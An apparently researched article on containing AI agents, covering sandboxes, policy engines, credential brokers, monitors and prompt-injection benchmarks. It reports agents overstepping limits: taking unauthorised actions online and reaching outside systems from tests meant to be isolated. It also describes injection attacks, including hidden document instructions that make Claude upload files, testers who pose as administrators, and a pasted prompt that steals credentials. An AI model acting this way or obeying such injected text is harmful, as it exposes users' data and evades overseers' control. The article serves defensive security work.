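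The claude.ai chatbot runs code in a container that it discards after each session. The code can't touch the user's computer, so the container mainly has to protect Anthropic's servers and keep customers' data separate. But this also means the agent has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's own folders.

A coding agent would be of little use without access to the user's files and tools, so Claude Code runs on the user's machine. Anthropic considers this acceptable because most Claude Code users are developers, who can read a command and often install software from strangers. When users began approving nearly every action, Anthropic added the operating-system sandbox. It lets the agent work freely within the project and reduced approval requests by 84%.

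The Claude Code sandbox doesn't confine everything the agent does. It covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can ask the user for permission to run it outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can block unsandboxed commands in both cases.

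Many people also never turn on a sandbox. In an informal survey, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Most of the contacts came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, so the figure is weak evidence about developers in general.

Anthropic didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands, so it gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval: a virtual machine with its own kernel, files and list of running programs. The virtual machine can access only a settings folder and the folders the user mounts. The user's credentials stay in the host's password store. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full administrator rights inside it.

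In the original version of Cowork, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception to the confinement. In Claude Code, by contrast, a persuasive injection or a tired user can get a command to run unconfined. However, Cowork stopped working if its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host, so that Claude could help fix the problem, and continued to run code inside the virtual machine.

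Anthropic says this made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still confines the code. That seems right for code the agent runs, but the harness on the host must now send all of it to the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine, and treats them like any other program the user installs. A hijacked agent that can call one of these servers may therefore do whatever the server allows, without being limited by the virtual machine.

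### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's guidance of January 2026 divides controls for coding agents into mandatory and recommended ones.

| Control | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Mandatory | Stops data theft and remote control |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Prevents many escapes and lasting changes |
| Block all writes to agents' configuration files | Mandatory | Protects settings that may run code outside the sandbox |
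| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides secrets and details of the machine |
| Sandbox the whole coding application and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers extensions and tools as well as commands |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Protects the host from kernel bugs |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break a limit | Recommended | Prevents later misuse of an earlier approval |
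| Supply secrets only as a task needs them, preferably through a credential broker | Recommended | Limits what a hijacked agent can use |
| Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Stops secrets and code from accumulating |

NVIDIA's mandatory controls address the damage an agent can do with ordinary commands. NVIDIA only recommends a separate kernel, which fits the earlier point that an attacker with open network access doesn't need a kernel bug. More surprisingly, it doesn't require a limit on reading files outside the workspace. If the network rule fails, or if the agent can repeat a secret in chat, that limit may be the only thing protecting the secret.

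NVIDIA arranges the rules in tiers. A company sets bans that no user can override. Within the workspace, the agent may read and write freely, apart from configuration files. The company or user lists a few exceptions for particular tasks, and every other action needs approval.

Those approvals should never carry over to later actions. A user might have a good reason to let the agent edit a start-up file once, but if the permission persists, an injection could use it the next day. Claude Code is less strict and lets users permanently allow a new website when they approve it. This reduces interruptions, but the list of allowed sites grows, and people may forget why an entry is there.

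In July, the team put control over who can use an agent ahead of the sandbox, after finding several agents that held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. A sandbox doesn't stop a stranger from asking such an agent to use the access it already has.

### Where the designs failed

Anthropic reports that the standard parts of its sandboxes, including gVisor and the hypervisor, have been dependable, and that the failures were in the parts its own engineers built around them. It therefore advises developers to use established components, which have survived years of attacks, and to review their own code most carefully.

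One failure occurred before the sandbox could help. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. It used to read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could contain commands that ran at startup, so a stranger who wrote the project could run code on the developer's machine without consent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed each one by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's settings. Designers should treat everything that happens when a project opens as input from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk.

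NVIDIA's ban on changing configuration files wouldn't have prevented these attacks, because the malicious settings arrived with the project and the agent changed nothing. NVIDIA lists this as a remaining risk, so it recommends sandboxing the whole application.

Another failure occurred at the network boundary. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list of approved destinations. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on those same servers. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

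Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of approved domains as a grant of every function available at that address. It had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but an approved domain is more than that, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*. For example, a site where people download software may also let them upload files or post messages, and an agent given access for downloads can do those things too.

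To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that passes requests to its servers only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests made with someone else's account are rejected. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the company's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. The drawback is that an agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

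Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Many companies install security software that monitors programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. This software treats the virtual machine as one program and can't detect what happens inside it, so it can't show security staff what the agent is doing. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't live monitoring. Some other sandboxes allow live monitoring. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes probes that report events inside the sandbox as they happen. A company that relies on quick detection should check what its software can monitor before it deploys an isolated agent.

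In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies paused some work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access in three of these incidents to a misconfigured environment at an outside testing company. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic planned changes to containment, monitoring and the models, and new rules for outside testers. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed with new safeguards.

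A sandbox may not enforce the limits its designers planned, so someone has to test it from the inside. For example, a developer can write a harmless program that tries to open a forbidden file and contact an unlisted server, then run it in the sandbox at setup and again whenever the configuration changes.

### Misuse of granted access

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it generally doesn't detect whether the agent is using that access as its owner intended. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a security test, with safeguards against hacking switched off, and the model took unauthorised actions online. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model didn't escape its sandbox and that the institute found no real-world harm.

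The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym agent with access to a reservation system. The developer had used a network rule to limit which part of the system the agent could call. The rule worked as written, but it was too coarse to limit whose reservations the agent could act on. CoSAI therefore recommends tying each permission to a person, an action, a particular resource and a condition.

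The same problem affects files. A hijacked Cowork agent can damage every document in a folder mounted with write access, because the virtual machine is meant only to keep the damage from spreading beyond that folder. A coding agent can make a harmful change to a program inside the sandbox, and the change leaves the sandbox when a developer accepts it and runs the program elsewhere. NVIDIA's guidance does not cover manipulated output of this kind and makes users responsible for checking it.

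Confinement therefore protects the two hypothetical agents to different degrees. The summariser needs no network access of its own and can read its files from a read-only folder, so a sandbox can block almost any harm except a false or misleading summary. The payment agent has to reach the bank. A network rule can limit it to the bank's address, but payments to an attacker and payments to a supplier both go to that address. The software has to check the account and amount in each payment to tell them apart.

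## The case for narrow tools and separate credentials

The tool call that requests a payment contains the account and the amount, so ordinary code can check both before any money moves.

Companies already control what employees and programs may do through accounts, roles and permissions that software enforces. Supporters of narrow tools and separate credentials would control agents the same way. They would use the prompt to describe the agent's job, but never to control which records the agent can read or which refunds it can issue.

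AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains the reasoning behind a product AWS sells. AWS favors treating the model as untrusted and putting the limits in the software that runs the model's tool calls.

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, give similar advice in a 2026 guide for companies that run agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they warn that users can persuade an agent to ignore any limit that exists only in its prompt. If a person can't open a record in the company's ordinary software, their agent shouldn't be able to open it either.

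### Four recurring failures

In July 2026, NVIDIA reported that the agents its red team managed to exploit typically had the same weaknesses.

| Weakness | What it allowed | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who uses the agent | Colleagues could use one employee's credentials through the agent | Admit only authorised users, and give the agent no more rights than the person asking |
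| Tools that can run any code | An attacker could have the agent write a script or install a package | Avoid command-line tools where possible |
| Open network access | An attacker could connect directly to the agent's machine | Block all destinations except those the task needs |
| Secrets in plain text | The agent could read out tokens from files and settings | Keep secrets in a separate manager, and issue short-lived tokens |

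The most common defence NVIDIA's testers met was a system prompt that told the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge its inputs or outputs. The testers often got past it by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the agent. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of its machine. The findings show how agents fail, but we can't tell how often because NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested.

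A list of approved commands also gave little protection. Coding agents routinely need `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, and `npm install`, which installs packages, and a judging model tends to accept both as normal work. But `pytest` runs whatever code the test files contain, and a package can include scripts that run during installation. An attacker who controls the test files or the package can therefore run any code through an approved command.

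### Narrowing a tool step by step

Suppose a shop's support agent has to tell a customer when order 1042 will arrive. The developer could give it any of these tools, from the broadest to the narrowest:

1. With a shell, the agent can write any command. It can look up the order, but it can also delete the orders table or send the customer list to another server.
2. With a fixed command, the agent can only start a script that prints today's deliveries. An injection can't change what the script does, but the script prints every customer's deliveries because the agent can't specify an order.
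3. With a template, the agent supplies an order number. The harness checks that it is a whole number and inserts it into a prepared query. An injected database command fails the check, but the agent can still ask for order 1043, which belongs to someone else.
4. With a filtered, read-only role, the harness uses a database account that can't change anything, and the query returns only the logged-in customer's orders.

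The last version might use this query:

```
SELECT status, delivery_date
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = :order_id
  AND customer_id = :session_customer
```

The model supplies `order_id`. The harness takes `session_customer` from the customer's login, and the model cannot set it. If an injection makes the agent request order 1043, the database returns nothing.

A developer with fifty queries may forget the last line in one of them. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a feature called row-level security that can add such a condition to every query on a table. The agent's account must not own the table, because PostgreSQL normally exempts owners. If the condition reads the customer's identity from a setting that a query can change, the model also must not be able to write its own queries.

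Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend filtering the results at this point, before they reach the model. The drawback is that the agent can't tell the customer whether other deliveries in the area are running late, as it could have with the fixed command.

### The Instagram account takeovers

In spring 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts through a support tool that used an email address the requester supplied. Meta had introduced its AI Support Assistant in March, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

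Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method, in which the attacker connected from an internet address near the victim's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password. Hackers used the method to deface the dormant Obama White House account and to seize short account names that they could resell.

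The attacks began around 17 April, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, but Meta didn't discover the flaw until 31 May. SecurityWeek reports that Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were potentially affected. The true number may be smaller, because some of them may have used the tool to recover their own accounts.

Meta wrote in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the tool "functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the requester's email address matched the one on the account. Attackers couldn't log in if the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

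The assistant could start a reset for someone else's account and have the link sent to a stranger's address. The reported method for getting it to do this needed no hidden instructions or elaborate story. A narrower tool would accept only the account name and send the link to the address on file. Even if an attacker persuaded the assistant to send many links, they would all go to the account's owner. People who had lost access to their email would need another route with stronger proof of identity.

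### A policy engine

A developer can build such checks into each tool, but in a large company the checks are then scattered across code that many teams maintain, which makes them hard to review. A policy engine is ordinary code that allows or refuses each tool call by written rules, and it lets a company keep those rules in one place. Rittenhouse and Johnson name Cedar, a permissions language that AWS developed, and Open Policy Agent as two ways to do this.

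The engine should refuse any call that no rule allows, like a default-deny network rule. In an example from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, an agent has a search tool and a delete tool, and the only rule permits searches. If a user asks the agent to search for some reports and then delete a record, the search runs but the engine blocks the deletion, even though no rule forbids it.

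A rule can also depend on who is asking and what the call contains. The following hypothetical Cedar rule covers refunds at the shop:

```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"RefundOrder",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  principal.role == "support" &&
  principal.region == resource.region &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

The principal is the user the agent is acting for, and the resource is the order. The rule permits a refund of up to $100 if the user works in support and the order comes from the user's own region.

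The user's role and region come from a signed login token, and the order's region comes from the shop's records. The model can't alter these, so an email claiming that the user is a manager has no effect. The model supplies the amount, but the rule limits it. AWS lists other attributes that a rule can check, including the permissions in the login token and identifiers such as a patient number.

A second rule might forbid refunds more than 90 days after the order. In Cedar, a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one, whatever their order. For a tool call *c*,

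*c* is allowed ⟺ at least one permit rule matches *c*, and no forbid rule matches *c*

People can still write the wrong rule. In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows bulk discounts unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old rule refused, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. AWS's analysis software translates both versions into mathematical formulas and reports that the new one is more permissive. This works because the rule language, Cedar, has no loops or stored state, but the software can't determine whether the editor intended the change.

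The engine also controls only the calls that pass through it. AWS's engine, for example, checks traffic sent to remote tools through its gateway. If the agent has a local shell with network access, it may be able to reach the same services directly.

When the engine refuses a call, the harness can give the agent the reason. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) uses these refusals as feedback, so the agent can make a new plan within the rules. This helps the agent finish legitimate work, but it may also help a hijacked agent find a harmful action that the rules fail to block.

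### Rules for a single task

A company-wide rule has to allow whatever any legitimate task might need. An office assistant sometimes has to send email, for example, but it doesn't need to while summarising an inbox. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write a separate policy for each task, and ordinary code to enforce it. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that is in an email:

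1. The model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that let the agent read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and post messages.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model limits posts to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

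In both the second and the fourth steps, text from an email prompts the agent to do something new. Progent can't tell which request is legitimate, so it requires approval for any new permission. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, software that determines whether a logical formula can be satisfied, checks for every possible argument that the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink between approvals. This limit holds even if an injection manipulates the model that writes the policies.

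A smaller set of permissions may still be the wrong one. After the second step, the agent can post to anyone on Slack. If an injection caused the model to limit posts to the attacker's Slack name, the new policy would pass the check.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted injections. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent much less useful. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent in these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

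In these runs, software automatically approved every new permission to simulate a careless user, so the results show how well the model wrote policies but don't measure the benefit of requiring approval. The first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request for more permissions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were requests for more permissions.

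The choice of tasks may have helped. Wang and colleagues found that the user's request fully specifies most tasks in existing benchmarks. A model can write a tight policy for such a task at the start, but not when the agent has to discover what to do next.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a malicious tool result may cause an update that relaxes those policies. The solver detects any such relaxation, but a person may still approve it.

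### Whose authority the agent uses

The engine can enforce a rule about users only if it can identify which user the agent is acting for. An agent can have its own account or use the user's, but either option alone causes problems.

If a company's assistant has one account that can read every department's files, a trainee could ask it for the payroll, and the assistant would become a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. Matching the agent's rights to those of the person asking, as NVIDIA advises, would prevent this. But an agent that simply logs in as the user can do everything the user can, whether or not the task requires it. The company then can't tell from the logs which of them acted, and it can't lock out the agent without locking out the user.

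AWS's *Agentic security* recommends giving every agent its own identity, with temporary credentials for a limited purpose. This is compatible with NVIDIA's advice if each request identifies both the user and the agent. The service can then allow only what all the relevant limits permit:

allowed actions = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ rights needed for the task

OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access to online services, has a procedure for this called token exchange. A token is a piece of data that shows a service what its holder may do. If an agent has to read a user's calendar, the exchange could work as follows:

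1. The user logs in, and the harness receives a token for that user.
2. The harness sends this token to the company's authorisation server, along with proof of the agent's identity.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token that names the user and the agent. The new token allows only reading the calendar, and it expires after ten minutes.
4. The calendar service checks the new token, returns the entries and records both names in its log.

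A thief who copied the new token could read one calendar for at most ten minutes. The standard also lets the server issue a token that names only the user, but then the logs would not show that the agent was involved.

A separate identity also lets an administrator disable the agent's account if it misbehaves, while the user carries on working. The server then stops issuing tokens to the agent, but those it has already issued may work until they expire. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, and don't check with the server that it is still valid.

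Because a hijacked agent can do a lot in ten minutes, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend revoking its credentials, blocking its network access, disabling its tools and restricting its data all at once. They also recommend having software suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person.

When one agent passes work to another, the harness can repeat the exchange and give the second agent fewer rights than the first. AWS warns that permissions can otherwise expand unnoticed along a chain of agents, even in a company that assigns permissions by role.

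### One request through a credential broker

Developers often store secrets in environment variables, settings that programs running in the same environment can read. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs there. But an agent with a shell can print the variables.

A credential broker is a service that adds a secret to an approved request, so that the agent never has it. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for sandboxed agents, in which a proxy outside the sandbox adds the secret. Docker can also fetch the secret from the password manager 1Password. Suppose an agent has to read an issue on GitHub, and the user keeps the GitHub token in 1Password:

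| Moment | What the sandbox contains | Where the real token is |
|---|---|---|
| The user sets up the sandbox | A placeholder, such as `proxy-managed` | In 1Password, while Docker stores only a reference to it |
| The agent requests the issue | A request containing the placeholder | In 1Password |
| The proxy finds that the request matches an approved service | The placeholder | On the user's computer, outside the sandbox, after Docker fetches it |
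| The proxy sends the request | The placeholder | In the request to GitHub, and in Docker's cache |
| GitHub replies | The text of the issue | In Docker's cache, for 55 minutes by default |

Other companies offer the same arrangement. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) shows how to use it with agents on Google's Gemini service. GitHub's command-line program won't run without a token, so the agent gives it the word "dummy", and a proxy later substitutes the real token. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how a developer can also have Anthropic renew OAuth tokens when they expire.

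An attacker who persuades such an agent to reveal its token gets only the placeholder. But a hijacked agent can still use the real token by sending requests through the proxy. If the token allows changes to all of the user's repositories, the agent can make those changes, so the user still has to create a token with narrow rights. Docker also has an optional setting that passes real OAuth tokens into the sandbox, which weakens the protection.

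### Separating the proposal from the execution

A broker keeps the secret from the agent but still lets the agent act with it. A developer can also give the right to act to a separate program that holds the credentials. The agent then only proposes an action, and the program decides whether to carry it out.

At the hypothetical shop, the agent might propose a refund of $80 for order 1042. A separate refund service looks up the order and confirms that the customer paid at least $80 for it and has not already received a refund. It then returns the money to the card used for the purchase. It records the proposal's number, so that submitting the same proposal again has no effect.

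The refund service takes only the order number and the amount from the agent, and looks up everything else. If it accepted a card number from the agent, an injection could redirect the money. If it accepted a statement that a manager had approved the refund, the agent could in effect approve its own proposals. Instagram's recovery system had this kind of flaw when it used the address the requester supplied.

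The agent must also be unable to change anything the executing program relies on. Cline's sorting agent could make such changes, which exposed the publishing keys.

### Misuse within the rules

Suppose the customer falsely claims that the parcel arrived damaged. The order is real, the amount is below the limit and the money would go back to the right card. The agent's proposed refund therefore passes every check, even though the shop doesn't owe the customer anything.

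Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't prevent attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. For example, an attacker might trick a shopping agent into preferring one product over others the user could equally well have bought. Most of Progent's failures on ASB came from attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers think even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

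In *The Meta AI security incident shows the risk of unauthorized agentic workflows*, Vissers argues that the Instagram attack was also a misuse of permitted actions. Verifying an email address, updating an account and sending a reset link can each be reasonable, but combining them for the wrong person caused the harm. He concludes that companies also need to monitor how agents behave, a service his own company sells.

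Meta's letter, which came out after he wrote, weakens this example. Comparing two email addresses would have stopped the attack without any analysis of the sequence of steps.

His argument applies better to the shop's refunds. An agent could issue fifty refunds of $100 in an hour, and each would satisfy the Cedar rule, because the engine evaluates each call separately. The developer could prevent this by having the harness add up the day's refunds and supply the total as another attribute. But this works only if the developer anticipates the problem, whereas monitoring may also detect patterns that nobody anticipated.

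Before adjusting the rules that monitoring uses to detect attacks, Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour. Help Net Security notes that the riskiest agents are already running during that month. Default deny works from the first day, but it doesn't establish whether a customer is telling the truth. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send high-impact actions to a person, however confident the model is. The shop still has to rely on the model's judgement of the customer's story when a refund is small enough to go through automatically.

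## Whether model resistance can replace hard limits

A shop that lets an agent issue small refunds relies on the model to judge the customer's story, because no rule can establish whether a parcel arrived damaged. A developer could extend this trust to everything the agent does, by training the model to ignore injected instructions and using other models to check what it reads and does. The developer could then drop the hard limits, which ordinary software enforces whatever text the model produces.

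### The case for relying on the model

Many tasks require an agent to follow text that a stranger wrote. If a user asks a coding agent to set up a project, the agent has to follow the installation steps in the project's README. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, because the user has authorised the agent to act on what it finds. A rule that stops outside text from influencing actions would block both attacks and the installation. A capable model could install the software and ignore an unrelated step.

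Unlike CaMeL and Cedar, which protect a tool only if someone has written correct rules for it, a model trained to detect theft may detect it in a tool without rules. It may also detect misuse that the rules allow, such as fifty refunds in an hour. When an AI company releases a more resistant model, its customers benefit without rewriting anything.

Hard limits also fail when people get the rules wrong. The Cowork proxy that let a user's files out was enforcing its list of approved domains correctly, but the list allowed more than Anthropic had realised. So neither hard limits nor model resistance is completely reliable. Anthropic relies on the model where it can't control the environment, and it designed Claude Code's auto mode for that situation, with a classifier that approves or blocks actions.

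### How the layers work

OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red learned through self-play, with rewards for finding successful attacks. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the main model to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. Without the legitimate tasks, a model could resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

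A classifier can check incoming text before the main model reads it. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that can inspect the results, and Anthropic notes that a small, fast model is enough for this. Anthropic prefers to inspect results live, despite the delay, because once an injection has made an agent steal data, the theft appears in the log only as a successful, authorised request.

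The developer has to choose how suspicious a text must be before the classifier blocks it. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection, and the classifier catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless results. Out of a million results, it would flag 99 injections and about 10,000 harmless results. Raising this threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more injections through.

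Another classifier can check the agent's actions. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review feature that uses a second model to judge certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If the second model considers a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. A model still makes the decision, even if ordinary code enforces it.

A monitor reads a longer stretch of the agent's work, so it may detect a harmful pattern that no single step reveals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that read the full record of a run, including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Inside OpenAI, the monitors alert people who can stop the work. But an alert that arrives after a payment or an upload can't undo it.

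### Attack success rates

The security firm Gray Swan runs arenas where people try to hijack AI agents, and builds benchmarks from the attacks. Anthropic reports that on one of these, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. The success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to what the model does.

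Older models did much worse. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on a Gray Swan test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results on a newer benchmark, and OpenAI reports its own results on a larger set of Gray Swan attacks.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
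|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark, as Anthropic reports it | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark, as Anthropic reports it | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer benchmark, as Anthropic reports it | – | 20.0% within 15 |
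| GPT-5.6 Sol | Larger set, as OpenAI reports it | – | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Larger set, as OpenAI reports it | – | 8.5% within 15 |

The results for Opus 5 and Astra are not directly comparable. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic's figures come from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. OpenAI's come from 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate differs by seven percentage points between the two sets of results. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's results, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. Opus 5 may therefore be more resistant, but those ratios could change with the choice of attacks. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

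Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the document. Ranking it against Astra would require testing both models on the same attacks with the same safeguards.

### What an average hides

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 independently had a 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once in about 99% of cases. The Decoder gives 63%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Let *p*ₛ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario *s*, and let *m* be the number of scenarios. If the attempts within each scenario are independent, the average chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

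(1/*m*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ₛ)^*n*]

Suppose a benchmark has ten scenarios. Nine resist every attack, and each attempt in the tenth has a 1% chance of success. The average success rate is 0.1% for one attempt. Over 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the tenth scenario and no chance in the others, so the average is 6.3%. Both averages are close to Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7.

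Many other combinations would fit those figures, and the example doesn't show that Opus 4.7 has such a weak spot. But an attacker who found one would have a 63% chance of success, while the developer would see an average success rate of about 6%.

Published results vary widely with the kind of work. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that used the coding result to judge an agent for its accounting software would badly underestimate the risk.

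Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 trails larger Claude models on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly when it operates a computer through the screen. Companies often choose small models for repetitive work, so a result for the largest model may not apply to the agent they run.

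### Why fixed tests overstate safety

A fixed test uses attacks collected earlier, often because they worked against older models. A developer can raise the next model's score by training it on similar attacks, but a real attacker can study the new model and write different ones.

Let *A* be the fixed set of attacks and *P*(*a*) the chance that attack *a* succeeds. A fixed test with one attempt estimates the average over the set:

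(1/|*A*|) Σ *P*(*a*), taken over all *a* in *A*

An adaptive attacker looks for the largest *P*(*a*) among the attacks they can devise. If they can also use the attacks in the set, this maximum is at least the set's average and may be far higher. Allowing 15 attempts makes a fixed test harder, but doesn't add attacks designed for the new model.

On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker, built with a Gray Swan tool called Shade, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment. Safeguards reduced this to 2.09%, still about four times the benchmark rate. The scenarios also differed, so the attacker's adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

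In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These defences predate the newest models, so the result is better evidence about how researchers had tested the defences than about Opus 5.5 or Astra.

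Of the 37 attack papers Wang and colleagues reviewed, 14 used automated searches to find effective attacks, but researchers still mostly tested defences on attacks written by hand or generated from simple rules. Wang and colleagues warn that such testing creates a "false sense of security". In their own tests, filters that check text were efficient but didn't reliably stop sophisticated attacks.

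OpenAI's internal tests have a related limitation, because GPT-Red supplies attacks for both training and testing. OpenAI reports that resistance to injections in outside content rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On outside attacks from Gray Swan, the failure rate fell only about threefold. The tests use different measures, but the contrast is a reason to give more weight to tests with attackers that played no part in training.

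An attacker that OpenAI hadn't used for training wrote half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra. In a separate test, attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt in the attacker's budget. Astra improved on earlier models here too, which is better evidence of general resistance than a high score on familiar attacks. But these tests measured whether users could get harmful help, and a model may respond differently to an instruction in an email or a web page.

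### The theft that looked like a user's request

In Anthropic's February exercise, a deceived employee pasted a prompt that made Claude steal cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result shows that the failure wasn't a rare accident of sampling, but it doesn't show how often pasted prompts in general would succeed.

Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that conflict with what the user wants. In the usual attack, a user asks for a summary, and a web page contains an instruction for the agent to upload a password. A classifier can detect that the upload doesn't match the request. In the exercise, the request itself included the theft, so there was no mismatch to detect.

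Better training might make Claude question any request to send credentials to an unfamiliar address. But developers sometimes have good reasons to move credentials between machines, and a model can't always check whether the address belongs to the company. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

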